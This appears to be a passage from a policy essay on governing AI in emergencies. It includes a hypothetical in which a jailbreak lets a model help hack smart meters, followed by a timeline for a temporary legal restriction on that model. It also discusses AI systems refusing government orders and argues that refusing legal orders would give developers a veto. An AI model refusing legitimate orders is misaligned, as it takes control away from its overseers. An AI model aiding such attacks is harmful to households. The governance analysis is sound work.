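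Officials can reduce these risks by using AI mainly for work that people can check. Every factual claim should link to its source, and the government should not rely on a tool made by the company under investigation or a direct rival. Officials can use another developer's model to look for missing options, though models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. The decision-maker should write the reasons themselves and be able to defend them without the tool. Reviewers should receive a record of the officials' prompts and the tool's responses.

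Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse to carry out illegal orders. This could stop some abuses, but people often disagree about whether an emergency order is legal. A model that refused a legal order would give its developer a kind of veto over an elected government. When a model refuses an order, the dispute should therefore go quickly to a judge, who would decide whether the order is legal.

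### Ninety-six hours

Suppose a country has put these ideas into law. The law lets its AI commissioner restrict part of a model for 72 hours if two independent teams confirm a serious danger. On Monday at 9 a.m., a security company reports that a jailbreak lets people use Kestrel, a popular AI model, to hack smart electricity meters and cut off power to homes. Kestrel runs only on its developer's computers.

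| Time | What happens | What the five tests require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | A duty officer records the warning and checks the list of triggers | Evidence: a record of who found the flaw and how | The list is out of date and doesn't mention meters |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | The developer and power companies receive written notice | Objections: a chance to reply by 6 a.m. on Tuesday | Someone leaks the jailbreak |
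| Monday night | Two teams test Kestrel separately | Evidence: tests that don't share the same method | A tester has a financial interest in the result |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The commissioner signs a 72-hour partial restriction | Decision-maker and end: one name and one expiry time | The alarm is false, or the order is too broad |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The commissioner briefs a judge and a committee of legislators from all main parties | Accountability: full access to the evidence | The briefing leaves out the doubts |
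| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The commissioner publishes the reasons | Evidence and accountability: enough detail to question the order | Secrecy hides a weak case |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The judge hears the developer and affected users | Objections: a chance to change or end the order | The judge simply trusts the commissioner |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | The committee votes on renewal | End: a new decision, based on new evidence | Renewal becomes routine |
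| Friday, 9 a.m. | The order lapses unless the committee has renewed it | End: no action needed to lift it | The danger continues |
| Within 30 days | An independent reviewer reports | Accountability: public questions and possible consequences | Nobody acts on the report |

The list of triggers includes power stations but not meters, so the law has a general clause for similarly serious dangers. The duty officer can use it only if the chief scientist also signs. Without that second signature, the officer could use the clause as an excuse to investigate anything.

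One tester turns out to own shares in Kestrel's developer, so a colleague from an allied country's institute takes over by video link. One team gets the jailbreak to work in nine of ten attempts, and the other, which wrote its own tests, in eight. The best open-weight model succeeds in only one of ten attempts, so restricting Kestrel should make a difference.

The commissioner's staff estimate that an attack would do £50 million of damage. Blocking requests about meter software would prevent £47 million of it and cost users £2 million. Shutting down Kestrel would prevent all the damage but cost users £30 million. The shutdown would cost an extra £28 million to prevent the last £3 million of damage, so the block is better even if the danger is certain. The commissioner orders the block and exempts the power companies' security teams, who need Kestrel to find and repair the flaw.

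The published reasons describe the danger and the test results but leave out the jailbreak. The judge and the committee see everything, and the law requires the commissioner to publish the rest once the power companies have repaired the meters. On Wednesday a small solar panel installer tells the judge that the block has stopped it from connecting panels to customers' meters. Nobody had thought to warn the firm. The judge keeps the order in force but tells the commissioner to exempt registered installers.

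On Thursday morning, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can hack the meters as easily as Kestrel can, so the block now prevents very little. The commissioner asks for a renewal anyway, arguing that some attackers will not bother to switch models. The committee votes seven to four against renewal and asks the power companies to disable remote disconnection until they have repaired the meters. The order lapses on Friday.

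The reviewer appointed by the committee finds the original order reasonable but the request to renew it poorly supported. The reviewer also examines a sample of warnings that led to no order and that the judge never saw. One is an email that a meter engineer sent five months earlier, describing the same flaw. The duty officer had marked it "not AI" and closed the file. At a public hearing, the committee asks the commissioner why nobody forwarded the email to the energy regulator.
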